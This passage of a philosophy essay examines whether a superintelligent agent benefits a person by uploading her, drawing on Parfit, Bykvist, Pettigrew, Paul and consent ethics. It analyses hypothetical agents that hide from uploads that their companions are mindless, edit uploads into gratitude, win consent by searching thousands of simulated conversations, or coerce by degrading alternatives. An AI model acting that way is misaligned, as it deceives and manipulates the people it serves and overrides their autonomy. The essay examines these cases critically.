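james oofou (2025), in *What life will be like for humans if aligned ASI is created*, a forum post about life as an upload under a friendly superintelligence, argues for mindless companions. If the other inhabitants were conscious, the agent would owe them good lives too, and the world could no longer be the best possible one for the upload. There is something to this. *Reality+* includes a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or five "zombies" who act like people but feel nothing. Chalmers says most people he has polled would spare the human. If they are right, mindless companions make few demands on the agent,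 and Maya could be as rude to them as she liked.

But these companions are convenient because they aren't conscious, and for the same reason they can't be friends. If relations between conscious beings have value of their own, as Chalmers thinks, a world with no other conscious beings lacks something of great value. The designer of Maya's world therefore has to choose between conscious companions, whose interests limit what it can do for her, and non-conscious ones, who give her only the feeling of company.

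### Knowing where you are

Nozick's machine makes people forget that they plugged in. An upload with intact memories remembers being a biological person, so Maya will know that she is in a simulation unless the agent hides it. The agent might also hide the smaller fact that the other inhabitants have no minds. james oofou expects it to do so, because knowing this might "cheapen" the experience.

A hedonist should approve of the deception, provided Maya never discovers it. If she learns after 80 years that her husband was never a person, the discovery could harm her more than the deception benefited her, and a very long life leaves many chances for her to find out. On an objective list theory that includes knowledge, the deception harms her even if she never finds out, and being wrong about who loves her is worse than being wrong about what the mountains are made of.

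On the preference theory, she is worse off if she wants to know the truth about her marriage, as most people do. Because she has been lied to, she also doesn't know to ask for a husband who has a mind.

Virtual realism makes some deceptions less serious. Chalmers argues that people who have spent their whole lives in a simulation without knowing it are right about most things. When they say that there is a tree outside, they mean the sort of thing they have always called a tree, and there is one. They are wrong only about what trees are ultimately made of. This argument works less well for Maya, who learned the word "tree" from biological trees. If the agent tricks her into thinking that she still lives on Earth, she is wrong about the tree, the garden and the planet. The argument applies least to newly converted people, though perhaps after a few centuries they would come to use "tree" to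 mean the virtual kind.

Hiding the truth from Maya can also require serious interference with her mind. Christopher Belshaw argued against Nozick that "You are, as you know, nothing special", so if you suddenly found yourself rivalling Proust, you would notice that something was odd. To stop you noticing, the machine would have to erase so much that the person enjoying the success might not be you. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this worry because Nozick's story implies that the person survives. An agent converting Maya can't simply assume that she survives. If her survival depends on her memories and character, every memory the agent removes to protect a secret weakens her connection to the person who is supposed to benefit from the conversion.

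The deception is much less worrying if Maya asks for it herself. Seth Herd, commenting on james oofou's post, imagines uploads temporarily blocking their memories so that a simulated struggle feels important. On the preference theory, this does no harm because they chose it. On an objective list theory, the loss of knowledge is small and temporary, a bit like forgetting the theatre during a good play.

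### Would Maya get bored?

Most of the benefit in Maya's example comes from the length of her life as an upload. Philosophers disagree about whether a very long life is worth having. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 45% said they would choose immortality and 41% said they would not.

The best-known case against a very long life is in a 1973 essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams about a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos has taken an elixir that has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years, the same length of time Maya gets as an upload. Everything now bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies.

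Williams thought this was more than bad luck. He argued that people's reason to go on living comes from what he called categorical desires, which don't depend on already expecting to be alive, such as wanting to finish a book or see one's children grow up. Someone who lives long enough faces a dilemma. If her character stays the same, she will eventually satisfy or give up her categorical desires, and everything that could happen to a person like her will have happened. If her character keeps changing so that new things interest her, it is no longer clear that the later life gives the earlier person what she wanted.

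John Martin Fischer replied that many pleasures are repeatable. Climbing a particular mountain to prove you can is worth doing only once, but people who have had enough good food, music or sex want them again after a while. This is a good answer to the claim that boredom is inevitable, although a life of only repeatable pleasures might strike Maya as a long holiday.

Elina's situation was also unusually bad because everyone she loved grew old and died, whereas Maya could have the company of other uploads who live as long as she does. Williams's dilemma is about living forever, so it gives no reason to think that boredom sets in after 300 years rather than 30,000.

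An agent with access to Maya's mind could also prevent boredom by changing her. Herd suggests that uploads could adjust how bored or excited they feel. But Williams thought that a person who isn't bored may have failed to notice or reflect enough. If the agent removes Maya's boredom at the ten-thousandth performance of the same opera, she has a pleasant evening, but there may still be nothing new in it for her. james oofou is more worried about the other side of the dilemma, that an upload will drift away from the person she was, and recommends a larger memory and a more rigid personality. The larger memory may help, but a rigid personality makes boredom worse, because someone whose tastes never change has fewer new things to enjoy.

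Ulatowski (2026), in *Do digital immortals dream of offline afterlives?*, argues on different grounds that nobody can live indefinitely as a digital person. The upload would have many memories of a bodily life, such as weddings, births and breakfasts. To understand them, it would have to know what it is like to be an embodied mortal. Ulatowski thinks it can't conceive of this, because embodiment is a transformative experience, one so different from anything else that you have to go through it to know what it is like.

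This would be a serious problem for a digital being that had never had a body. But if the upload is Maya, she has had one, and she went through the transformative experience before her digital life began. People who go blind as adults can still understand their memories of seeing. Ulatowski describes the digital immortal as a replica, so his argument seems to depend on the view that the upload is someone new, which would be a bigger problem for Maya than memories the upload can't understand.

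Hedonists think the ten-thousandth opera is worth as much as the first if it feels as good. On their view, if the agent could produce the pleasure directly, it wouldn't need to provide an opera or a world of any kind. Few people find this attractive. When Inglis asked people at a Chinese university whether a future in which every sentient being was plugged into a pure pleasure machine would be good, only 5.3% said yes. Some of the others may have imagined that the pleasure would get dull, though the story rules that out.

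On the preference theory, a long life stays good as long as Maya keeps wanting things and getting them. On the objective list theory, the answer differs for each good on the list. She could run out of achievements that mean anything to her, but there is no obvious limit to how much she could know, and a friendship of 200 years might well be better than one of 20.

Suppose Williams is partly right, and a simulated year starts out as good as an ordinary one but gets steadily duller, so that it is worth nothing to her after 150 years and less than nothing after that. The value of the first *T* years is then

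$$V(T) = 5T - \frac{T^2}{60}.$$

If Maya stops at 150 years, her life as an upload is worth 375 units, against 200 for the ordinary life she gave up. If she has to go on for the full 300, the bad years cancel out the good ones, for a total of zero. Conversion benefits her by 175 units in the first case and harms her by 200 in the second, although the first 150 years are the same in both.

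## Does satisfying a person's preferences benefit them?

A converting agent could answer most complaints about simulated life by saying that it gives people what they want. This is a serious defence on the preference theory. If Maya wants 300 years in a simulated world, the agent benefits her by providing them, even if someone else would find them dull. But her preferences can conflict, and they can change with what she knows and what happens to her, so the agent has to choose which to satisfy.

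### What she would want if she knew more

Suppose Maya turns down conversion because she thinks the scan is painful, which it isn't. Her present preference is to stay as she is. Her informed preference, the one she would have if she knew the relevant facts and made no mistakes in reasoning, might be to accept. An agent that serves only her present preferences can take advantage of her ignorance, for example by offering her 300 years as a simulation without mentioning that it plans to reclaim the hardware after 50. If the agent serves her informed preferences instead, it has to work out what she would think, and can then overrule everything she says.

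Informed preferences can also be very strange. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, borrows an example from John Rawls of a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. The man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but still prefers counting grass. An agent could let him do this for a thousand years using almost no resources, and if informed preferences determine what is good for him, hardly any life would be better for him. Parfit thinks such cases cast doubt on the preference theory if we can appeal to them, and he doesn't accept the reply that real people never want anything so odd.

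### A forest to walk in, or a forest

Maya has a forest behind her house. She wants to keep walking under trees, and she also wants the forest to exist. If the agent turns the forest into computronium and gives her a realistic simulated one, she can still take her walks, but the forest no longer exists. She may also want to hear her children laughing in the next room, and want the people laughing to be her children and not copies. A better simulation can improve the walks and the laughter, but it can't satisfy her preferences that the forest exist and that the people laughing be her children.

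On the view Parfit calls Preference-Hedonism, the only preferences that matter to a person's welfare are those about what they can detect by introspection. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he preferred thinking in torment to being confused and euphoric. Preference-Hedonism, unlike ordinary hedonism, implies that his life went better without them. An agent that accepted Preference-Hedonism couldn't simply flood Maya with bliss if she preferred to think clearly, but it could deceive her as much as it liked, provided she never noticed. On what Parfit calls the Success Theory, all her preferences about her own life count, including her preference not to be deceived.

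Even the Success Theory doesn't automatically count a preference about the forest. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease, strongly wanting him to recover, and never learning that he did. It would be odd to say that the recovery made Parfit's life better, so the Success Theory leaves out desires that aren't about one's own life. He also imagines an exile who can't contact his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this is terrible for the child, but on the Success Theory it isn't bad for the exile. If their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, it is bad for him even if he never finds out, because he wanted to be a successful parent and wasn't.

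If Maya merely liked the idea of the forest, its destruction harms her no more than the avalanche harms the exile. If she spent 20 years replanting it, its destruction does harm her, because it undoes one of the main things she tried to do with her life. Secretly swapping her son for a copy would also harm her, because living with her son is part of her own life. Parfit adds that her death would make no difference, since it would only ensure that she never finds out. So the agent can frustrate these preferences even if conversion kills her.

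Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, wants more than experiences. The futurist Greg Stock once told him that pills would replace the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than the real thing. Yudkowsky answered that he would make sure never to take them. He wants the discovery to be real as well as enjoyed. He would also refuse to live among mindless simulated lovers, even if he could forget what they were. And he cares whether people achieve things by their own efforts or because some hidden power arranged it.

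Like refusing the experience machine, this doesn't prove that getting what he wants would make *his* life better. He talks about where he is trying to steer the future, so some of his preferences look like Parfit's wish that the stranger recover.

Parfit ends the appendix with a theory that would support Yudkowsky more directly. On this theory, enjoying many kinds of thing has no value by itself, and neither do knowledge and love without any enjoyment. But it is good for someone to have knowledge or love while strongly wanting it. An upload who enjoyed proving a new theorem would meet the theory's conditions, whereas one who was blissfully in love with a mindless character would have only the enjoyment.

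### When conversion changes the preferences

So far, Maya has wanted the same things before and after conversion. Suppose instead that conversion changes what she wants. Beforehand, she rates life outside the simulation at 80 and life inside it at 20. Afterwards, she rates life outside at 10 and life inside at 100.

| | Life outside | Life inside | Effect of conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's ratings, if she is still outside | 80 | 20 | −60 |
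| Her ratings as an upload | 10 | 100 | +90 |

The earlier self counts a loss of 60 and the later self a gain of 90, though both may have their facts right. Simply adding these figures to get a net gain of 30 would ignore that the 20 and the 10 used to calculate them are both ratings of a life by someone who isn't leading it.

Bykvist (2007) argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that ratings like those should be ignored. In one of his examples, a philosopher must choose between teaching in Oxford and becoming a folk fiddler in Sweden, and will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. Bykvist thinks that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. Maya would rate her life at 80 if she stayed unconverted and at 100 if she converted, so on this view conversion benefits her by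 20.

This requires the two selves to use the same scale, and Bykvist acknowledges that such comparisons are controversial. If the agent made the upload more effusive about everything, her rating of 100 might reflect no more satisfaction than Maya's 80 did. The loss of 60 and the gain of 90 each come from one self's ratings, so they don't depend on comparing the two selves.

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives the earlier self more of a say. He treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times, and proposes that whichever self is deciding should use a weighted average of all their ratings. The average for each option includes the future selves who would exist if the person chose it. If Maya stays outside, all her selves rate that life at 80. If she converts, her earlier selves rate the life inside at 20 and her later ones rate it at 100. Let *w* be the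 combined weight of the earlier selves. Conversion is then better when

$$20w + 100(1-w) > 80, \quad \text{so} \quad w < 25\%.$$

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), a short account of his book on the subject, Pettigrew argues that future selves must get some weight because the decision affects them, and that past selves may deserve some too if their sacrifices put the present self where it is. He admits that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room", and the choice of weights changes what Maya should do. If she and the upload count equally, life inside averages 60 and she should refuse. If each self is weighted by how long it lasts, and Maya is 40, her earlier selves account for 40 of 340 years, so they get about 12% of the weight and she should accept.

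The agent can also change the ratings. If it can make an upload who rates life inside the simulation at 1,000, Pettigrew's method favors conversion unless the earlier selves have about 94% of the weight. Pettigrew designed the method for choices such as whether to adopt a child or emigrate, in which the option chosen doesn't control how highly the person will rate it.

### Desires made to be fulfilled

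Parfit describes someone who offers to give you a new desire and the means to satisfy it, by injecting you with an addictive drug and supplying you with plenty more for life. You will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire will become very painful if you don't fulfil it within an hour, but otherwise neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. You will spend the rest of each day as you do now.

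If a life's value is the sum of its fulfilled desires minus its frustrated ones, he has done you a great favour by making you an addict. Suppose each morning's fulfilled desire adds 10 and your standing regret about being an addict subtracts 1 a day. Over 300 years, the sum rises by almost a million, though you feel no extra pleasure. An agent that wanted to maximise this sum could give Maya desires like these and fulfil them, so it would have little need to build her a world.

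Parfit considers ignoring desires that people would rather not have, but this would also rule out the desire to be free of pain, since people in pain would rather not have that desire either. He prefers to count only global preferences, which are about a life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. You would rather not be an addict, both before the first injection and after years of them, so the drug doesn't benefit you. He also says that he would globally prefer 50 superb years to an endless life that was barely worth living, even though a long enough life of that kind would have the bigger sum. (Maya's thin years at 2 units are presumably better than barely worth living, so she could agree with him and still choose 300 of them.)

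Appealing to global preferences works well in the drug case because those preferences stay the same. In Maya's case they reverse. Considering her life as a whole, she prefers to live outside the simulation, while the upload prefers to live inside it. Asking which preferences she would prefer to have doesn't help either, because these second-order preferences often change along with the first-order ones, as Pettigrew points out about parents.

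*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a man who can take a pill that would replace his desires and attachments with new ones and leave him more satisfied by every general measure. Nobody deceives him about his relationships or achievements. If subjective well-being is all that matters, he should take the pill. Anyone who thinks he would lose something by taking it must hold that his existing attachments matter for more than the satisfaction they bring.

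Bykvist also describes a pattern of preferences that illustrates his disagreement with Parfit. Suppose a gloomy man called Omar could be converted. If he stayed outside the simulation, he would rate life there at 0 and life inside at −2. Conversion would cheer him up but leave him homesick. As an upload, he would rate life inside at 6 and life outside at 8. He would prefer life outside whether or not he was converted, so on Parfit's view conversion would be worse for him. But he would like the life he led only if he was converted. Bykvist concludes that a person's preference between two lives doesn't determine which is better for them.

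Omar is probably better off happy and homesick than gloomy at home. But an agent that can cheer him up during a scan could presumably have cheered him up at home instead, giving him the life he would rate at 8.

Some preferences stop mattering when they change, and others don't. According to Bykvist, many people want to be married only if they will go on wanting it. Ideals aren't conditional in this way. Someone who wants to be honest wants this even for a future in which they have become a liar and don't mind. If Maya rated life outside at 80 mostly for the coffee, an upload who no longer likes coffee has lost little. If she rated it at 80 because she thinks people should bring up their own children, the upload's indifference doesn't remove Maya's objection and may be what she dreads most.

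How long Maya has had a preference may also matter. In *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) considers the objection that desire theories misjudge how fleeting desires, long-standing desires and changes in a desire's strength affect well-being. Satisfying a wish Maya has had since childhood seems to benefit her more than satisfying an equally strong one that the agent installed this morning.

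### Sour grapes

People also change their preferences without anyone else's help. In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they were sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people unconsciously form to fit the options they have. He distinguished these from preferences that people deliberately train themselves to have. Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women who have gone without enough food, education or respect for so long that they no longer object. She argued that their lack of complaint doesn't show that they are doing well.

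An uploaded person who can't go back is like the fox who decided that the grapes he couldn't reach were sour. If she decides that real forests were damp and full of ticks, she may have learned something about forests, or she may just be adapting to their loss. Elster thought it mattered whether a person is free to do otherwise, because a lack of alternatives can't explain why someone prefers a thing she could give up. Her contentment would therefore be more convincing if she were able to leave, even if she never did.

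Not every adaptation is suspect. Most people would admire someone who loses the use of their legs and comes to love chess. To distinguish such cases from the ones that worried her, Nussbaum relied on a list of things everyone should have access to, such as bodily health and education. This is close to an objective list. A pure preference theorist can't use such a list, so they struggle to explain what has gone wrong for an upload who has happily adapted to too little.

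### The upload's thanks

CelestAI would reply that nearly everyone is glad afterwards. Pettigrew discusses a test based on this kind of later approval, which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges. A nudge is a small change to how a government or company presents a choice, which steers people towards one option. It passes the test if the people it influenced are happy about it once they know how it worked. Pettigrew imagines a person who is firmly against adopting a child. The government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail until they give in. They come to love the child, and when they learn what the government did, they are glad. The nudge passes the test, but it still seems incompatible with their autonomy.

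Pettigrew's case is about autonomy, and the new parent in it may well be better off. The parent's gratitude is decent evidence of this, because plenty of parents who weren't manipulated are grateful too. The upload's gratitude is weaker evidence, because the agent may have produced it directly.

Suppose uploads who have benefited thank the agent 99% of the time, and the agent has adjusted those who have not so that they thank it 98% of the time. Their thanks, like an upload's claim to be conscious, should then hardly change anyone's estimate of whether they benefited. If the agent leaves their judgement alone, the figures might be 90% and 20%, and thanks would raise the chance of a benefit from 50% to about 82%. It therefore helps to find some uploads who complain, because unanimous delight could come from very good lives or from an agent that edits people until they are delighted.

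The upload's reasons for thanking the agent matter too. If she says she had expected to be lonely and isn't, she is correcting a prediction, and Maya would have accepted the correction. But if she says she used to care about her children and is relieved to be rid of the worry, Maya would have been horrified. The agent should get little credit for this second kind of thanks, even if it is sincere.

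Readers of "Friendship is Optimal" have argued about what an agent may do to change someone's mind. One would let the agent tell Lars new facts, point out that his preferences conflict, or give him a moral argument he hasn't heard, but not hum a tune that happens to overwrite a preference in his brain. Another replies that a clever agent wouldn't need the tune, because everyone's preferences are inconsistent somewhere and it could use the inconsistencies to lead Lars, one reasonable step at a time, to whatever preferences it wanted him to have. This reply is strong because honest arguments can still mislead if the agent leaves out the ones that point the other way. Lars's agreement is therefore better evidence when the agent would have been just as ready to talk him out of it.

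On some preference theories, including Bykvist's, the upload's life is good for her because she favours it, so her contentment is more than evidence that she benefits. What caused her to favour it might then seem irrelevant. But Bykvist notes that many such theorists count only autonomous and authentic desires, which could exclude the ones the agent installed. These theorists then have to explain why a desire installed by an agent counts for less than one that came from parents or genes, since nobody chooses those either.

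### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for an advanced AI, to keep it from serving whatever people happen to want at the moment. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. The proposal was for humanity as a whole, but an agent could apply the same method to Maya alone by extrapolating her in many ways and looking for what all the versions want.

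B, in the forum dialogue, agreed to be uploaded on a promise like this, and his preferences turned out to conflict. Ordinary people's preferences can conflict too. Suppose Maya would rather live in a city than a forest, in a forest than by the sea, and by the sea than in a city. No home is best for her, because whichever one the agent picks, she would prefer another. More knowledge might remove the inconsistency, for example if she has never lived by the sea and would hate it. But which preference she gives up might depend on which home she tries first, in which case her extrapolated wish partly reflects the order the agent chose.

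Bykvist gives a more general reason to expect disagreement. What people would want with full information depends on the character they start with, so learning all the facts needn't make different possible selves agree. The philosopher in Oxford and the fiddler in Sweden could each know everything about both lives and still prefer their own. Some readers of the pony story go further and think nearly anyone would develop nearly any human preference under the right conditions. If so, the agent could extrapolate Maya's preferences to almost anything.

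The agent could still act on wishes that all or most versions of Maya share, even if six out of ten chose conversion and four refused. Every version would presumably want to avoid years of agony, and most would want to know whether their children were alive. But the agent would find no definite preference about conversion itself, so under Yudkowsky's rule it would leave her as she is. If it converted her first and extrapolated afterwards, it would start from the upload, who rates life inside at 100, and more of the versions would probably want to stay.

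## When would consent make conversion acceptable?

If extrapolating Maya's wishes gives no clear answer about conversion, the agent can ask her. If she gives valid consent, the agent doesn't wrong her by destroying her brain.

But she may still end up worse off, like the kidney donor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that no theory of well-being implies that consent or autonomous choice always makes a patient's life better.

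In medical ethics, consent is valid if the patient is competent to decide, understands enough of the relevant facts, and agrees voluntarily. Doctors may not carry out a substantial procedure on a competent adult without her consent, even if she agreed several times before changing her mind. In the forum dialogue, B's AI kept reminding him that he had signed up, but in a hospital his earlier signature would not permit the procedure once he said no.

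Competence is the easiest condition for an agent to meet. CelestAI's rule fails it because CelestAI accepts consent from people who are drunk, but a more scrupulous agent could wait until they are sober. The condition is harder to meet if the agent offers to make Maya more intelligent so that she can weigh the arguments properly. The improvement might change what she cares about, so she would first have to consent to it with her current intelligence.

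### Telling her what nobody knows

The agent can't tell Maya whether she will survive. Agar calls the risk that uploading fails "ineliminable". But patients can give informed consent to procedures whose results nobody can predict, as long as they know this. The doctor in Hayworth's aneurysm story does nothing improper by offering an untested operation.

Hiding what is known is another matter. Bromwich and Millum (2013) begin with the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where researchers in 1963 injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the cells were. They argue that consent can be valid even if the patient doesn't understand everything the doctor ought to disclose. On this view, a patient who skims the leaflet may still have consented, but one whose doctor tore out a page has not. (A doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should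 still try again.)

A consent leaflet for conversion would need careful wording. Telling Maya "you will wake up in a simulated world" assumes that the upload is her, and telling her "you will die and a copy will replace you" assumes that it isn't. In one forum discussion, someone who believes he would survive as an upload says he is happy to describe the choice without that assumption, as either the death of one body and the creation of another or the continued survival of a single body. A good leaflet would describe it this way and add that nobody can be sure whether the new mind will feel anything.

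It would also include what the agent does know, such as any plan to reclaim the hardware after 50 years. If the agent hides that, Maya's consent isn't valid.

### A life she can't imagine

Even if Maya somehow knew that she would survive, the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences suggests that she would still lack knowledge she needs. Santa Clara University's *Transformative Experiences Redefining the Challenge of Informed Consent in Modern Medicine* explains that these experiences are epistemically transformative, meaning they teach people what theory can't, and personally transformative, meaning they may change people's values or sense of who they are.

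Paul's best-known example is the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have already done it and tell you that it's marvellous, but they can't explain what it is like to someone who is still human. So you can't imagine your life as a vampire well enough to say how good it would be for you, and becoming one may change what you care about. Maya is in much the same position, and she too has enthusiastic friends.

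Some philosophers think this is a serious problem for medicine too. In *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023) argue that informed consent is inadequate for such decisions, which patients and clinicians face together despite an imbalance of power and expertise. The imbalance between Maya and a superintelligence would be far greater.

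A post on a BMJ blog, answering a version of Paul's argument about abortion, notes that medical law already lets people make their own decisions about organ donation, high-risk surgery and refusing treatment at the end of life, even though these decisions involve deep uncertainty. The comparison only partly helps Maya. Doctors can tell a kidney donor how thousands of earlier donors have fared, but the agent may have edited the earlier uploads, so their accounts may not be reliable.

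Paul argues that nobody can rationally decide to have a child by imagining what having their own child would be like and scoring what they imagine. But Rushton, in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, quotes her as writing that the lesson is "not that the decision to have a child can never be made rationally". Maya could decide on other grounds, such as wanting to stay alive long enough to finish her novel, or wanting to discover what being an upload is like, whether or not she ends up enjoying it.

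Maya needs to know less to consent than to compare the two lives rationally. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, she has to understand what she is authorising. She can understand that the agent will destroy her brain and run an emulation of it even if she doesn't know what her daily life will feel like afterwards. Similarly, people can consent to becoming parents without knowing what parenthood will feel like.

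Refusal requires even less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a competent patient who refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. Some philosophers would allow doctors to operate, since he doesn't rationally want the disability that will follow, but ordinary practice forbids them to force the operation on him. If ordinary practice is right, Maya's refusal binds the agent even if her reason is bad. The same rule protects the refusal of Hayworth's patient, who dies as a result.

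### Finding the right words

A superintelligence might be able to get almost anyone to consent to conversion. The philosopher Robert Noggle has suggested that manipulators try to give people beliefs, desires or emotions that the manipulators themselves consider faulty. On this account, an agent manipulates Maya if it frightens her with a flood it knows isn't coming, but persuades her if it warns her about a real one. The account handles lies and guilt trips well, but a superintelligence might be able to get consent without using either.

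Suppose that only one in every 1,000 honest conversations the agent could have with Maya would end with her agreeing. The agent tries out 10,000 of them on a model of her. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 99.995\%.$$

The agent then has the successful conversation with the real Maya. Everything it tells her is true, and she says yes. But her answer mostly reflects how hard the agent searched, since an agent looking for a refusal would have found one much more easily. If she would have said yes in 900 of the 1,000 conversations, the agent wouldn't have needed to search, and her answer would be much more clearly her own.

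A rare conversation can still be a good one, because it might contain the one argument that answers her real worry. So the agent should also let someone equally capable argue the other side, and let her change her mind at any time before the scan. Better still, it could stop searching and have every candidate read the same leaflet.

(There is a further problem with trying out conversations. An accurate enough model of Maya would be an upload of her. The agent would have uploaded her without permission in order to find out how to ask for permission.)

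Keeping the AI out of the room might not be enough. *3. Uploading*, a forum post on the ethics of uploads, raises the concern that humans who upload early could enhance themselves and gain superhuman powers of persuasion over everyone else. If Maya's sister had uploaded last year and since become a thousand times more persuasive, Maya might find her harder to resist than the AI, and the sister might believe she was doing Maya a favour.

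People can validly agree to some of what a superintelligence proposes. Otherwise, nobody could validly accept a cure for cancer from one. But a patient who accepts a cure can usually talk to other patients and her own doctor. Maya needs independent advice more than that patient does, and the agent is well placed to keep her from getting it.

### Offers, threats and an emptying town

An agent can also get agreement by changing what happens to people who refuse. In "Coercion" (1969), Nozick roughly defines a proposal as a threat if it makes refusing worse for someone than it would be in the normal and expected course of events, and as an offer if it makes accepting better. "Expected" can mean what someone predicts or what morality requires. In Nozick's example, an owner who beats his slave every day says he won't beat him tomorrow if the slave does him a favour. This is better than what the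 slave would predict, but the owner is threatening something he has no right to do.

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer settled on a moral baseline for judging whether a proposal is coercive. On his account, a proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they have a right to be and they have no reasonable alternative to accepting.

Suppose the agent ruins Maya's water supply in spring, reducing the value of her 40 remaining years from 200 units to 40. In summer it proposes a simulated life worth 100. Accepting would now make her 60 units better off than refusing, so the agent can truthfully call this an improvement. But she had a right to her water. The agent carried out its threat before making the proposal, and a delay of a few months doesn't make the proposal an offer.

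Now suppose the agent damages nothing. The doctor chooses to upload, then the baker does, then Maya's brother. Staying is again worth only 40 units to Maya, but nobody has threatened her, and she had no right to make the baker stay. By Wertheimer's test her consent can be valid, just as a patient can validly agree to surgery when the only alternative is dying of cancer.

This conclusion depends on what the agent owes to the people who stay. If it has taken control of most of the economy, it plausibly owes them at least food, medicine and a working power supply, which it could easily provide. Withholding these until they agree would be a threat. But even if the agent fulfilled this duty, her brother would still be gone, and his absence might finally persuade her.

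An offer can put pressure on people even if nothing bad happens to those who refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the philosopher David Velleman's argument that closing off the option of euthanasia could increase patients' autonomy, because it would free them from family pressure to use it. Similarly, once uploading is available, Maya's children may regularly ask her why she still has a body, which nobody asked before. *3. Uploading* describes a hypothetical society in which only "breeders" remain biological, and they upload as soon as they can.

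This gives an agent a reason to limit its offer even if each person who accepted would be giving valid consent. The agent might answer questions about uploading but never bring up the subject. CelestAI, by contrast, never stops asking people to upload.

### Is it like agreeing to die?

If the upload won't be Maya, she is agreeing to her own death. Where assisted dying is legal, a competent request usually isn't enough. Oregon also requires that doctors expect the patient to die within six months. Dutch law requires unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement. By these standards, Maya might qualify for conversion if she were terminally ill, but not if she were healthy and found the idea exciting.

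Someone who takes a lethal drug wants to die, but most people who upload want to avoid dying, so in that respect uploading is closer to a dangerous operation. Surgeons, too, would distinguish between the two Mayas. They might attempt an operation with a 7% chance of survival on someone who would die tonight without it, but they would refuse to perform it on someone healthy, even if she had signed a consent form.

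Valid consent may remove a person's own complaint, but both practices show that other people can still have good reasons not to carry out what she has agreed to. A surgeon has to live with the result, and may worry that the next patient will be less sure. A defender of uploading could reply that society lets healthy adults climb mountains that kill a fair number of climbers. But climbers do the climbing themselves, and few people would want a superintelligence to offer everyone such a dangerous climb.

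### Who condemns mind uploading?

Michael Laakasuo, a psychologist at the University of Helsinki, has run several studies of what ordinary people think about uploading. Each study uses a story in which a scientist gradually uploads himself with tiny machines, his body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. People then rate how much they agree with statements such as that he acted in a morally correct way or that he should be punished.

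*What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies that used this story, with 952 people in all.

| Participants | What varied in the story | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 268 Americans online | Nothing | Religious people and those who valued moral purity condemned the scientist more; science fiction fans condemned him less |
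| 160 visitors to a Finnish library | Whether he moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain | No effect; purity and science fiction predicted people's views again |
| 221 visitors to the same library | Whether his heart kept beating, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards | Neither had an effect; people more easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned him more |
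| 303 Finnish students online | Nothing | Purity, sexual disgust and science fiction predicted people's views again |

These patterns recurred, but in the last study the three traits together accounted for only about 9% of the variation in people's answers.

The third study also measured attitudes to suicide. Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, and conclude that people see uploading as extending life rather than ending it. But they describe higher scores on the suicide scale as meaning greater acceptance of suicide, and participants with higher scores approved of uploading more. If that description is right, the result is the opposite of the one they report, and some participants may have seen uploading as a death the scientist was entitled to choose. The link disappeared once the analysis included participants' broader moral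 views, so it is weak evidence either way.

In a later study, *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 1,007 English-speaking adults. They had predicted that people with more psychopathic traits would approve more of uploading, but that link was weak and depended on the details of the analysis. In an exploratory analysis, they found a firmer link with Machiavellianism, which they measured with statements such as "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way". They take this as support for the worry that callous people would adopt the technology first. But the simple correlation was only 0.18, and approving of the scientist is different from wanting to do the same. People who accepted harming one person to save several also approved more of uploading.

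In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) compared approval with the same people's other answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, approval averaged 4.58 among people who believed death was the end, 4.21 among the unsure, and 3.91 among those who believed in an afterlife. People who felt strongly that their lives mattered approved less.

None of these studies varied consent. The scientist always uploads himself, so participants never judged someone who uploaded another person. Their average ratings were still close to the middle of the scale, even though he risks only his own life, so people evidently object to something besides a lack of consent. A version in which he uploads his sleeping assistant would show how much consent affects their judgments.

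### Does anyone defend forced uploading?

On an internet forum, a poster who thinks uploading is impossible complained that many people on both sides of the AI safety debate seemed to want to force "digital life" on everyone else. A commenter replied that the post had mixed up three claims: that uploading can't happen, that it is bad to upload the willing, and that it is bad to upload the unwilling. The commenter thought nobody disputed the third and called forced uploading "a pretty crazy position" that none of the people cited in the post had defended. Someone can think that people who refuse uploading are missing a great experience without wanting to force it on them.

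The author answered that force could take other forms, such as making people provide for digital minds that can't support themselves, or giving most of humanity no say in who uses the rest of the universe. These worries are reasonable, but they are about sharing resources and power. The commenter seems to be right that hardly anyone openly defends uploading people against their will.

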